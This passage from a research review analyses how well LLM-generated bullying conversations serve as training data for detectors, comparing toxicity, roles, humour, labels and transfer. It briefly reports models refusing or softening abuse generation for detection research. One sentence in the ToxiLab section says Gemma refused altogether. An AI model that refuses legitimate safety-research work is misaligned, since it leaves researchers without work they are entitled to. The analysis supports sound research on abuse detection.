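JSD can also miss differences in the amount of toxicity, because it compares each role's share of the total score. ToxicBERT's average scores for the students' messages are 0.27 for bullies, 0.24 for the bullies' supporters, 0.18 for the victim's supporters and 0.06 for victims. If a generator's messages scored twice as high for every role, the shares would be the same and the JSD would be zero.

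Grok's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for toxicity by role is 0.012, the lowest of the three generators, but Kazemi and colleagues found that its toxicity scores differ from the students' by 0.18 on average. That is about as large as the students' own average score across the four roles, 0.19. GPT-4o also has a low JSD, but it scores lower than the students in every role, with an average of about 0.03. Llama's scores are closest to the students', with an average difference of 0.06, but its messages from bullies' supporters are much less toxic than the students'. Kazemi and colleagues' conclusion that all three generators largely preserve the structure of toxicity therefore refers to how the roles rank, not how toxic each one is.

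The researchers name GPT-4o as the closest match to the students in how swearing is spread across the roles, with a JSD of 0.028. But Grok's JSD is 0.007, and a lower value means a closer match, so Grok is closest by their own measure. They add that GPT-4o's apparent similarity probably reflects suppressed swearing and not faithful imitation.

The unit given for the swearing rates is also wrong. Kazemi and colleagues define each role's rate as swear words per 100 words, and give 8.7 for the students' bullies and 1.71 for their victims. But the rate for the whole corpus is 0.78, and an overall rate can't be lower than every group's rate. The figures make sense as percentages of messages, since 6 of the victims' 351 messages is 1.71%. On that reading, the students' bullies swore in 8.7% of their messages, Llama's bullies in 8.9% and Grok's in 37.6%.

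### "You" and "I"

Bullying is usually directed at someone, so pronouns give a rough idea of who is talking to whom. The table shows pronouns as a percentage of all words, with "I" standing for all first-person pronouns and "you" for all second-person ones:

| | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies: "you" | 7.5% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Bullies: "I" | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
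| Victims: "you" | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Victims: "I" | 7.6% | 11.0% | 9.7% | 13.0% |

All three generators reproduced the general pattern in which bullies say "you" more than victims do and victims say "I" more than bullies do. But every generator used "you" less than the students did in every role, including both groups of supporters. Synthetic bullies may talk about the victim more than they talk to him.

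The victims' messages differ most. The students who played victims used about 1.3 first-person pronouns for each "you", compared with 2.9 for Llama's victims, 4.3 for GPT-4o's and 8.5 for Grok's. The students seem to have answered their attackers, while synthetic victims mostly talk about themselves.

Translation may affect these counts a little. Italian speakers usually leave out "I" and "you" as subjects because the verb ending makes them clear, so the translators had to add them. But the same tendency appears in *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which doesn't involve translated messages from teenagers. Language models that tried to calm online quarrels used "you" less often than human mediators did and wrote much longer messages.

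### How each role behaves

Grok gave each role almost exactly the same share of the messages as the students did, and Llama came close. GPT-4o gave the bullies 18% of the messages, compared with 29% in the students' conversations, and the victim's supporters 43% instead of 29%. The victim's side wrote 58% of the messages in GPT-4o's conversations, whereas the bullies' side wrote a small majority in the students' conversations.

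Kazemi and colleagues had a GPT model classify messages as commands, accusations, apologies or defence, and they treat the first two as signs of power. In the students' conversations, commands and accusations made up 9.1% of the bullies' messages and 4.8% of the victims'. Bullies also had the higher share in the conversations from all three generators. Kazemi and colleagues interpret this difference as the power imbalance that defines bullying.

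Among the students, the victim's supporters used commands and accusations most, at 19.8%. This measure of power therefore probably also counts resistance to power, in messages like "leave him alone". In GPT-4o's conversations, the bullies' supporters used commands and accusations most.

The differences in defence and humour are larger:

| Share of the role's messages | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
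|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's supporters: apology or defence | 24.7% | 71.0% | 80.7% | 99.1% |
| Victim's supporters: humour | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Bullies: humour | 13.3% | 10.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Bullies' supporters: humour | 16.3% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

Students who played the victim's supporters spent about three-quarters of the time on something other than defence, including attacking the bullies and making jokes. Grok's supporters, whose role is to support the victim, defend the victim in nearly every message. Victims also defend themselves or apologise more often in the synthetic conversations, doing so in 59% of victims' messages written by Llama and 77% of those by Grok, compared with 50% of those by students.

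Averaged over all roles, about 10% of the students' messages were humorous, compared with about 4% of GPT-4o's, 3% of Llama's and under 2% of Grok's. This is a serious shortcoming, since classmates often bully by making fun of someone, and joking is also the easiest way for a bystander to join in.

A GPT model classified the messages, so some of these differences may reflect how it classifies each kind of text. For example, it could recognise a supportive message more easily when another model has written it in a full sentence. If it missed some of the students' sarcasm, the real gap in humour would be even wider. Some of the authentic figures also rest on very few messages, such as the victims' humour rate of 0.57%, which represents two jokes. The gap in defence among the victim's supporters is too large for either problem to explain easily, but smaller differences between generators are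 less reliable.

### Kinds of insult

General insults are the most common type of bullying in all four corpora. In the authentic conversations, they account for 42% of the bullying, followed by curses and exclusion (20%), defamation (11%) and sexist insults (8%). GPT-4o comes closest to this mix, with a JSD of 0.032, compared with 0.074 for Grok and 0.080 for Llama. JSD compares only the proportions of each type, so it doesn't measure how harsh GPT-4o's insults are.

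Grok and Llama both wrote too many sexist insults and insults about the victim's relatives, and too few messages that encourage the bully. Grok also wrote some racist insults, which don't occur in the authentic conversations.

The synthetic messages may contain more insults about relatives partly because a larger share of them concern the homework story, in which a pupil's mother causes the trouble. Their surplus of sexist insults is harder to explain this way, because the story most likely to provoke such insults, about a boy who dances ballet, makes up 49% of the authentic messages but only about 40% of Llama's and Grok's. Comparing the corpora one story at a time would show how much the choice of stories matters, but the result for the homework story would be uncertain because it has only 130 authentic messages.

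Llama also seems to write too little defamation, but GPT-4o's labels for that type are unreliable.

### How hostility rises and falls

Kazemi and colleagues divided each conversation into twenty equal parts and averaged the toxicity scores in each part to see how toxicity changed over time. The students started out hostile, with averages between 0.23 and 0.26. The averages then fluctuated, peaked again at 0.26 around the middle, and fell to 0.13 by the end.

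A generator could match this curve in three ways. It could have its high and low points at the same times, spread its toxicity over the conversation in similar proportions, or reach similar levels. The correlation measures the first, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and −1 the exact opposite. JSD measures the second. For the third, the table converts the published overall distance into a typical error for each of the twenty parts:

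| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing (correlation) | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.33 |
| Proportions (JSD) | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Amount (typical error) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o follows the rises and falls in the students' hostility best, but its own level of hostility is far too low. Grok tends to become more hostile when the students calmed down. Llama does reasonably well on all three measures, though its correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the students' curve unexplained.

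The low JSDs are again less impressive than they look. If the students' twenty averages are spread fairly evenly between their lowest and highest values, a conversation with constant toxicity would probably have a JSD of about 0.004, which is better than any of the three generators achieved.

The authentic curve isn't very certain either. Each of its twenty points averages about 110 messages from ten conversations, so one heated exchange in a long conversation could have produced the peak in the middle. The calmer ending is more credible because the drop is larger, but ten other groups of students might have ended their quarrels differently.

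### What human raters thought

Three researchers, one a social scientist and two computer scientists, rated excerpts without knowing where they came from. They read 20 messages each from the beginning, middle and end of 33 conversations, nine of them authentic and eight from each generator. The excerpts showed the roles and the story. The raters decided whether each excerpt contained bullying and scored three other qualities from 1 to 5:

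| | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains bullying (majority of raters) | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Fits the story | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.74 | 4.94 |
| Roles are plausible | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Realistic exchange between teenagers | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.36 | 4.04 |

In 8 of GPT-4o's 24 excerpts, most raters saw no bullying. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o too often labeled its own mild messages as harmful.

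Llama's conversations scored practically the same for realism as the students'. But with about 25 excerpts from each corpus, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of at least 0.3 points. Llama's conversations could therefore be somewhat less realistic than the students' despite the similar scores.

The raters also didn't agree on which excerpts were more realistic. Their kappa for realism was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Kazemi and colleagues prefer another measure of agreement, which accounts for nearly all the scores being 4 or 5 and gives 0.86. Both figures can be right, because the raters agreed that almost everything looked realistic but often disagreed on which excerpts deserved a 4 and which a 5.

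The raters found Grok's characters more plausible in their roles than the students were, and thought its excerpts fit the story better. They were probably judging how well the characters matched their idea of a bully, a victim or a supporter. A supporter who defends the victim in every message fits that idea, whereas real teenagers get distracted and make jokes. None of the raters were teenagers, who might have found Grok's supporters less convincing.

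Conversations can look realistic to readers and still make poor training data. Llama's conversations were rated about as realistic as the students', yet the detector trained on them had a Harm-F1 15 points lower in the whole-conversation test. A rater has no reason to find it strange that no supporter jokes in a 20-message excerpt, because that could easily happen in a real chat. Nobody can tell from a single excerpt that it happens in almost every synthetic chat.

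### Readers are easier to fool than classifiers

Llama 3 also imitated people more convincingly than GPT-4o in a study of ordinary social media posts. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit discussions beside synthetic ones of the same length and structure. Participants picked out the human discussion 56% of the time when Llama 3 had written the other one and 66% of the time when GPT-4o had, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

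Those who did best at this task mostly relied on style. About half of them mentioned tone, including a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and others noticed that the models were too formal or polite. Some also found the synthetic comments too long, even though the models had instructions to roughly match the word count of the human ones.

A trained classifier does much better than a human reader. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained BERT to tell these replies from human ones, and it was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models,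 so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but BERT can clearly pick up differences that people overlook.

Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the model's replies more human. Describing the user's personality to the model made little difference. Showing it ten of the user's earlier replies lowered BERT's accuracy at distinguishing model replies from human ones by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. With the best methods combined, BERT was still 70% to 80% accurate. Replies from a larger version of Llama were no more convincing than those from a smaller one.

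Authentic examples helped most in these results, but the SynBullying generators were given none. The invented personas that Zhang and colleagues used made synthetic hate speech more varied, but may not have made it more like what people write.

Training language models on real messages can at least make their writing less mild. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that tweets with swearing were almost always written by humans, because language models have learned to avoid swearing. After further training on real tweets, the models swore about as often as people did. Those tweets had passed OpenAI's content filter, so the change didn't require extreme examples. Real examples can also make a model too toxic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), most of the models given a user's past tweets wrote replies more toxic than that user's typical tweet.

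### Do repeated insults make worse training data?

Few studies have linked measured differences in wording to how well a model trained on the text performs. Pletenev and colleagues tried to in their study of polite rewriting, where they attributed the weaker results of training on synthetic text to its small, repetitive vocabulary of insults.

Their counts support only part of this. The ten synthetic sets contain between 293 and 386 different insults, which is 1% to 25% fewer than the 390 in the human training data, so the generators did not use a small vocabulary of insults.

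There is better evidence that synthetic messages are repetitive, but not for every generator. One version of Qwen used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appears 6,080 times. Qwen's top word makes up 56% of all uses of its five most common toxic words, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% in the data from the smaller Llama model. By this measure, Llama was no more repetitive than people.

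The number of different insults in a training set doesn't predict how well the trained model works. Pletenev and colleagues combined politeness, preserved meaning and fluency into one score. The model trained on human data scored 0.481, while one trained on a synthetic set with 310 different insults scored 0.459 and one trained on a synthetic set with 386 scored only 0.338.

The text the generators started from mattered far more. Half of the synthetic sets began with polite sentences from the same dataset as the human examples, and models trained on them scored between 0.428 and 0.459, or 5% to 11% below the human baseline. The other half began with negative film reviews, and models trained on those scored 25% to 33% below the baseline. Most of that larger loss came from rewrites that changed the original's meaning, which has little to do with the range of insults.

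Human data therefore still does better in the fairer comparison, which uses the same starting sentences, but by much less than the headline figure of 30% suggests. Repetition may account for some of the remaining gap. Researchers could test this by limiting how often each insult appears in a synthetic set, leaving everything else unchanged, and retraining the model.

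## Why does transfer fail, and why does it depend on the generator?

Detectors trained on synthetic bullying seem to fail more because of the messages than the labels. It is less clear why Llama's messages make better training data than GPT-4o's or Grok's. GPT-4o's messages probably fail in large part because GPT-4o softens the abuse. The errors made by the detector trained on Grok's messages don't fit the obvious explanation that it learned to look for swearing.

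### Three kinds of mismatch

Let *x* stand for a message and *y* for its label, harmful or harmless. The probability that a message occurs with a certain label, *P*(*x*, *y*), breaks down in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x*|*y*).

The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that message *x* has label *y*. Training data can differ from test data in three ways:

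- The messages differ, *P*(*x*). A bully written by GPT-4o might say "Maybe you should find a hobby that suits you better" where a student would type "lol ballerina". A detector that has seen only the first kind of insult may not recognise the second.
- The share of harm differs, *P*(*y*). GPT-4o labelled 53.6% of Grok's messages as harmful, compared with 36.4% of the students'. A detector trained on Grok's messages will expect more harm and flag doubtful messages too readily.
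- The same message would get another label, *P*(*y*|*x*). The instructions that Kazemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o for labelling SynBullying list "Shut up!" as an example of a harmful message. Under the experts' guidelines, the same words can count as defending the victim.

Correcting for the different share of harm would not be enough, because that works only if harmful messages look alike in both corpora and harmless ones do too, which isn't the case here. If the share were the only difference, the developer could correct for it without retraining. For the Grok detector, this would mean multiplying the odds of harm that it gives each message by (0.364/0.636)/(0.536/0.464), or about 0.5. The detector would then flag a message only if the message's original probability of harm was above 67%, instead of 50%.

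The third kind of mismatch can arise even when every label is correct, because the detector classifies each message without the ones before it. Suppose "You're right!" is harmful after an insult and harmless otherwise. If it follows an insult 80% of the time in synthetic chats but only 20% of the time in real ones, the detector will learn to label the phrase as harmful, which will usually be wrong in real chats.

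### A limit on the error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that a classifier's error on a new kind of data can't exceed the sum of three terms. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives the formula, here with λ for the last term:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ.

The detector is *h*, and ε is the share of messages it gets wrong. S is the source domain, here the synthetic messages, and T is the target domain, the authentic ones.

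The middle term measures how different the two domains are. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that it compares how often two classifiers disagree with each other in each domain. Half of *d* is the largest difference in disagreement rate between the domains for any pair of classifiers of the chosen type. If two such detectors disagree on 5% of synthetic messages but 40% of authentic ones, then ½*d* is at least 35 percentage points.

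The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single detector can achieve on the two domains. It is large when the domains require contradictory rules. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers often assume λ is tiny. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that if it isn't, making the domains more alike may not help. For example, even if a generator imitated teenagers perfectly, a detector trained on its messages would be poor if they had the wrong labels.

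For a rough estimate, suppose each synthetic-only detector misclassified 10% of the messages from its own generator. In the 439-message test, the error rates were 24% for the detector trained on Llama's messages, 30% for GPT-4o's and 46% for Grok's. The last two terms of the formula would then have to add up to at least 14, 20 and 36 percentage points. The formula doesn't show how much of each total comes from unfamiliar messages and how much from contradictory labels.

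Some evidence suggests that λ is fairly small. Adding GPT-4o's messages to the students' messages in training lowered Harm-F1 on other student conversations by only 2.4 points, so one detector can learn from both with little loss in performance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because BERT might detect GPT-4o's style and apply a separate rule to those messages.

The bound is of little use for predicting how well a particular detector will work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the bound becomes loose when a classifier can easily tell the two domains apart. Pagan and colleagues' BERT could tell language models' social media replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. If a classifier did equally well on bullying messages, ½*d* would be at least 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and the bound would allow an error of more than 70%.

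The bound's middle and last terms are also the same in both directions, but the error rates differ. In the whole-conversation test, the detector trained on Grok's messages misclassified 42% of the students' messages, while the detector trained on the students' messages misclassified only 25% of Grok's. The bound also concerns overall error, so even a tight bound wouldn't guarantee that a detector catches bullying.

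According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, no training method that sees only source data (here, synthetic messages) can guarantee a low error on the target (authentic messages). An emoji that never occurs in the synthetic messages might be a greeting in one school and an insult in another, and the detector could not learn which from its training data. One recent approach also gives the learner unlabelled target messages and allows it to return no detector if they look too different from the source data. For bullying, this would remove the need to label authentic messages, but developers would still need access to children's private chats.

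### Why synthetic validation is misleading

Detectors trained only on synthetic messages often scored above 90% on synthetic validation messages, but those scores reflect only ε_S, the error on the source domain. They don't measure the two terms that account for poor transfer to human messages.

Kazemi and colleagues also used the synthetic validation messages to decide when to stop training and which version of each detector to keep. They may therefore have kept the versions that best recognised bullying in the generated messages rather than in the students' messages. Repeating the selection with authentic validation messages would test this.

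Testing on synthetic messages can also understate improvements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their smallest, least varied training set with the full one, Harm-F1 rose by about 6 points on machine-written messages, from 84% to 90%, and by about 16 points on human-written messages.

### Testing in the other direction

Kazemi and colleagues also tested reverse transfer, from the students' messages to those of each generator. The last two columns are reconstructed from Harm-F1 and accuracy, in the same way as the earlier recall figures:

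| Test messages | Harm-F1 | Harm-F1 from flagging everything | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 75.7% | 69.8% | 73% | 23% |
| Students | 68.2% | 46.5% | 68% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 | 61.7% | 55.7% | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 51.3% | 28% | 10% |

Grok's Harm-F1 is higher than the students' partly because more than half of Grok's messages are harmful, which makes high scores easier to get. The reconstructed rates are a better comparison, and by those rates the student-trained detector separates harmful from harmless messages almost as well in Grok's conversations as in the students' own.

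The detector flagged only 28% of the messages that GPT-4o had labelled harmful in its own conversations. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's messages expose blind spots in detectors trained on authentic data. That conclusion assumes the labels are right. Most human raters saw no bullying in a third of GPT-4o's excerpts, so some of the messages the detector missed may not have been harmful.

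A detector trained on the students' conversations recognises Grok's abuse, but one trained on Grok's conversations flags 48% of the students' harmless messages. Grok's abuse therefore can't be completely unlike the students'. The problem is more likely to be what a detector learns about harmless messages from Grok's conversations.

### Are the labels or the messages to blame?

The best evidence comes from *Synthetic vs. Gold*, although Kazemi and colleagues didn't present it as a test of causes. They trained BERT on the students' messages with the experts' labels, on the same messages with each language model's labels, and on messages that the language models had written. The table arranges the macro-F1 scores by writer and labeller, assuming that each model labelled its own conversations. All the training sets come from pools of about the same size:

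| Who wrote the messages | Experts' labels | Llama's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Grok's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77.0% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 45.1% | – |
| Grok-2 | – | – | – | 51.6% |

Replacing the experts' labels with a model's lowered performance by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Replacing the students' messages with the model's lowered it by another 10.2 points for Llama, 20.5 for Grok and 25.1 for GPT-4o. Replacing the messages therefore lowered performance about three to four times as much as replacing the labels.

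This is a partial test, because a model may label its own messages less accurately than it labels the students', and in the table those errors would look like a problem with the messages. But the errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

Other models besides GPT-4o also label too much as harmful. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, models trained on human feedback to be safe, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, apply abusive labels too often. Two models with simpler instruction training, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, apply them too rarely. The direction of the error stayed the same across several datasets and prompt wordings.

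### Softened abuse

GPT-4o tends to soften abuse, which could explain both ways its detector failed. If mild bullying is labelled harmless, the detector has few examples of bullying to learn from. It may also learn to flag ordinary chat when messages that mild are labelled harmful.

The same problem appears outside bullying conversations. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes an experiment in which language models had to explain why messages were toxic. The models often left out the offensive expressions that the detector needed to learn from, and the researchers had to design their prompts carefully to prevent this.

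No one has directly tested whether softening causes the poor transfer, but Kazemi and colleagues tested a competing explanation, a shortage of harmful training messages. In an appendix, they report that upsampling, which repeats messages from the rarer class to balance the two, raised the GPT-4o detector's macro-F1 from 45.1% to 53.6%.

This score and the accuracy of 71.7% imply that the detector caught about 20 of the 133 harmful test messages, up from about 6. A shortage of harmful examples was therefore part of the problem, but after correcting it, the detector still missed about 85% of the harmful messages. Upsampling changed macro-F1 by only about one point for Llama and Grok.

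Researchers could test whether mild wording explains the poor transfer by having a less restricted model rewrite GPT-4o's harmful messages in harsher language, with the plot, speakers and labels unchanged. The explanation would hold if a detector trained on the rewritten messages caught much more of the students' bullying than one trained on the originals.

### Exaggerated abuse

Grok's bullies swear far more than the students did, but no one has tested whether this makes transfer fail, and the Grok detector's errors don't fit that explanation. A detector might learn from this difference to treat swear words as the sign of bullying. It would then miss insults without swearing and flag friends who swear at each other in fun.

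Swearing can't have triggered most of the Grok detector's flags on the students' messages in the whole-conversation test. The detector flagged about 55% of those messages, but the students used only 6.5 swear words per 100 messages, so at most 6.5% of their messages contained one.

A better explanation may be that Grok's conversations contain too little ordinary chat. Its characters rarely joke, and the victim's supporters defend the victim in almost every message. The detector may have learned to treat messages as suspicious unless they are earnest and supportive, so it would flag students who joked or went off topic. The reverse results fit this explanation. The detector trained on students' messages, which include plenty of ordinary chat, raised far fewer false alarms on Grok's messages.

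This too is only an inference. A simple test would be to replace Grok's harmless messages with harmless messages from the students, keep Grok's abuse, and retrain the detector. The students' messages would have to come from conversations not used for testing. If false alarms fell sharply, developers might need to collect only harmless messages from people, which parents may be more willing to share than a record of bullying.

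### Narrow vocabulary

Pletenev and colleagues argue that a narrow range of insults makes worse training data. If they are right, models trained on more varied insults should have left fewer distinct insults in the test sentences they rewrote.

Pletenev and colleagues describe a clear correlation between variety and effectiveness, but it depends on the human data, which had both the most varied insults and the fewest left behind. Across their ten synthetic training sets, the correlation between the number of different insults in the training data and the number left behind is only 0.12, while their explanation predicts a negative correlation. Human data differs from synthetic data in many other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

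Vocabulary doesn't explain the ranking of the bullying generators either. GPT-4o used the widest range of words but produced the weakest detector by macro-F1. Llama and Grok had nearly identical scores for variety, but the detectors trained on their messages performed very differently.

Variety in a broader sense does matter, at least for hate speech. With 10,000 messages, Zhang and colleagues gained about 4 points by using eight generators instead of one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.004 over five training runs). Lack of variety is the only proposed cause supported by a controlled experiment, but the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from a wider vocabulary, more varied opinions or a mixture of styles.

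### Shortcuts

A detector takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is unrelated to harm. Detectors may score very high on synthetic validation messages because they use shortcuts, or because synthetic abuse is clearer than human abuse.

Messages from different generators differ in recognisable ways. Zhang and colleagues mapped PersonaHate's messages by meaning and found which generator's messages were closest to each part of the map. Claude wrote only 2.4% of the messages, but its messages were closest to 5.8% of the map, so they weren't just copies of what the other models wrote. The researchers warn that a detector may learn the quirks of particular generators instead of general patterns of hate.

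In the Dublin studies, each detector learned from one generator's messages, so the generator's overall style couldn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. The detector could learn a stylistic shortcut only if the generator's style differed between the two kinds of message. For example, if Llama wrote longer sentences for supporters than for bullies, the detector could learn to judge messages by their length.

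No one has published an analysis of which words or features the bullying detectors rely on. Researchers could start by training a detector only on message length, punctuation and the most common function words, such as "the" and "and". If it labelled synthetic messages accurately but failed on the students' messages, shortcuts would be a serious concern.

### Is bullying too subjective?

Before the Dublin studies, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* that synthetic data works badly when a task is subjective. They had GPT-3.5 write training data for ten tasks, including sorting news by topic, recognising spam and detecting humour. In a separate survey, 54 crowd workers compared pairs of tasks and judged which was more objective.

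With synthetic training data instead of real data, BERT's macro-F1 was on average 5.5 points lower on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 points lower on the six most subjective ones. Within most tasks, the detectors trained only on synthetic data also did better on messages whose labels people agreed on.

Subjectivity may not be the reason, however, because Li and colleagues also found that the synthetic data for the subjective tasks was less varied than the real data, and their study can't separate the two effects. The humour task makes the explanation especially doubtful. Crowd workers hardly agreed on what was funny, yet BERT trained on real data reached a macro-F1 of 97%. The labels therefore followed a pattern that a small model could learn easily, but GPT-3.5's examples didn't reproduce it, and BERT trained on them reached only 56%.

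Showing GPT-3.5 a few real examples with each request raised the humour score to 87% and reduced the average loss across the six subjective tasks from 27.4 to 10.8 points. Much of the loss therefore came from how GPT-3.5 wrote when it had no examples, and the Dublin generators had none either.

None of the ten tasks was abuse detection, and later studies of abuse don't show the expected pattern. Training only on synthetic data worked better for hate speech than for bullying, even though people agreed less on the hate speech labels, but the samples and tests weren't strictly comparable. Subjectivity alone also can't explain why Llama's data works better than GPT-4o's, since both models wrote about the same four cases.

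### Why the best labeller wasn't the best writer

GPT-4o could be the best labeller and still write poor training data, because recognising abuse and writing it are different skills. Safety training affects them differently, since a company has good reason to stop its model from insulting people but no reason to stop it from recognising insults.

PersonaHate contains stronger evidence for this, because four models served both as generators and as judges. The table compares how much hate speech each wrote with how well it recognised human-written hate speech in HateXplain:

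| Model | Hateful messages per 1,000 requests | Recall as a judge | Harm-F1 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 137 | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 97.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 5 | 96.6% | 81.8% |

Of the four models, the two that wrote the least hate speech were the best at labeling it, and the one that wrote the most was the worst. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that a developer can't choose a generator by how well it labels hate speech.

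Differences in toxicity may explain the ranking of Llama, GPT-4o and Grok as generators. GPT-4o wrote too little open abuse, Grok wrote too much abuse and too little ordinary chat, and Llama came closest to the students' level of toxicity. But with only three generators, many other differences would also fit the ranking. Llama could have done better because of its training data, its company's safety rules or some trait that no one has measured.

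### Other generators, older and newer

Open models also differ greatly in how well they generate abusive training data. *ToxiLab* (2024) compares six of them, giving each a role, a task and a few examples. At least 85% of the hate speech samples from Mistral and Vicuna were usable, compared with at most 30% from Falcon and at most 10% from Bloom and two sizes of Llama 2. Gemma refused altogether. The larger Llama 2 model succeeded at least 85% of the time when the task was to write attacks on political figures, so its success depended on the subject.

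The researchers then added synthetic messages to real training data. On hate speech, a simple classifier reached an F1 of 60.8% with Mistral's messages and 62.8% with GPT-4's. Training Mistral further on real hate speech lowered the score to between 54.0% and 59.0%, but training it on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual texts raised the score to as much as 67.2%. One of the remaining faults was misplaced politeness, as in "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

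These results support the idea that the choice of generator matters, but *ToxiLab* tests augmentation, not training on synthetic messages alone. It also doesn't report how the classifier performed without synthetic messages, so we can't tell from the scores how much they contributed.

A ranking of generators can also become outdated quickly. Llama 2 was among the worst generators of hate speech in *ToxiLab*, but Llama 3.1 was the most productive in PersonaHate. The requests were different, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer version. Still, Llama 3.3's success as a generator doesn't guarantee that the next Llama will be a good one.

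The bullying generators date from 2024 and early 2025, which is already old for this field. Kazemi and colleagues' September 2026 study of social patterns used the same conversations. Even PersonaHate, from November 2026, used generators from about 2024 and 2025. No one seems to have published a synthetic-only test on bullying with newer models.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The table of writers and labellers above has nine empty cells, and filling them would answer much of the question. Researchers would take equal numbers of messages from the students, Llama, GPT-4o and Grok, and have the experts and all three models label every set. They would then train BERT on each of the 16 combinations of writer and labeller, and test it on student conversations not used to train any of the detectors.

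Six of the missing combinations, such as Grok's messages with Llama's labels, need only language models. The other three need experts to label synthetic messages. Matching the size of the original training and validation sets would mean labeling 1,753 messages from each generator, or 5,259 in total.

Comparing detectors along a row would show how much the labels matter, and comparing them down a column would show how much the messages matter. The GPT-4o row would be the most interesting. If its messages produced a good detector once experts had labelled them, the problem would be GPT-4o's labels, but if the detector still missed most of the bullying, the problem would be the messages. If GPT-4o's labels worked well on messages from every source except itself, it would probably be failing to label the abuse it had softened.

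All labellers should see the same amount of context, and the four cases should have the same weight in every set. Labellers also differ in how many messages they call harmful, so each detector would need two versions, one with the labeller's own share of harmful messages and one with a fixed share. Newer generators could be added as extra rows.

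## Would moving between two human datasets cost as much?

Often it would, since detectors trained on messages written by people also lose much of their accuracy when the test messages come from another platform, period or topic, or when the annotators followed different rules. For hate speech, detectors trained only on synthetic messages have transferred about as well as those trained on a different human dataset. For bullying, nobody has compared these two kinds of training on the role-play corpus, so it is unclear how much of the Llama detector's 15-point deficit in Harm-F1 comes from the synthetic text and how much from the move to a new corpus.

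This matters to developers who have no messages from the children they want to protect. The Dublin baseline was trained on conversations from the same source as the test, but these developers have to choose between synthetic messages and human messages collected elsewhere.

### Why a fall in F1 is hard to interpret

Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, trained a detector on a Dutch role-play corpus in which 200 adolescents aged 14 to 18 acted out bullying on a closed social network. They then tested the detector on two sets of real messages. Harm-F1 was 66.7% on 363 messages donated by teenagers who had been bullied and 27.3% on posts from the Dutch part of ASKfm.

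Bullying makes up 42% of the donated messages but only 11% of the ASKfm posts, which could explain some of the detector's apparently far better transfer to the donated messages. Suppose a detector always flags 70% of harmful messages and 30% of harmless ones. If 42% of the messages are harmful, its precision is 63% and its Harm-F1 is 66%. If 11% are harmful, its precision falls to 22% and its Harm-F1 to 34%, even though it separates harmful from harmless messages equally well.

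Subtracting the trivial baseline removes much of this effect. Flagging everything would score 59.0% on the donated messages and 19.5% on ASKfm, so the role-play detector beat that rule by 7.7 and 7.8 points. It transferred about equally poorly to both. (The paper's text gives 51.6% for ASKfm, but according to its table that is the score for training on ASKfm and testing on the role-play.)

A second reference point is the in-domain score, which a detector gets when its training messages come from the same source as the test. For Dutch ASKfm this was 59.8%, or 40.3 points above flagging everything. The role-play detector's 7.8 points are 19% of that. In general,

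share of gain kept = (transfer score − trivial baseline) / (in-domain score − trivial baseline).

A result of 100% means the outside data worked as well as data from the test's own source, and 0% means it worked no better than flagging everything. Results can also be above 100% or below 0%. No one can calculate this percentage for the donated messages, because Emmery and colleagues never trained a detector on them.

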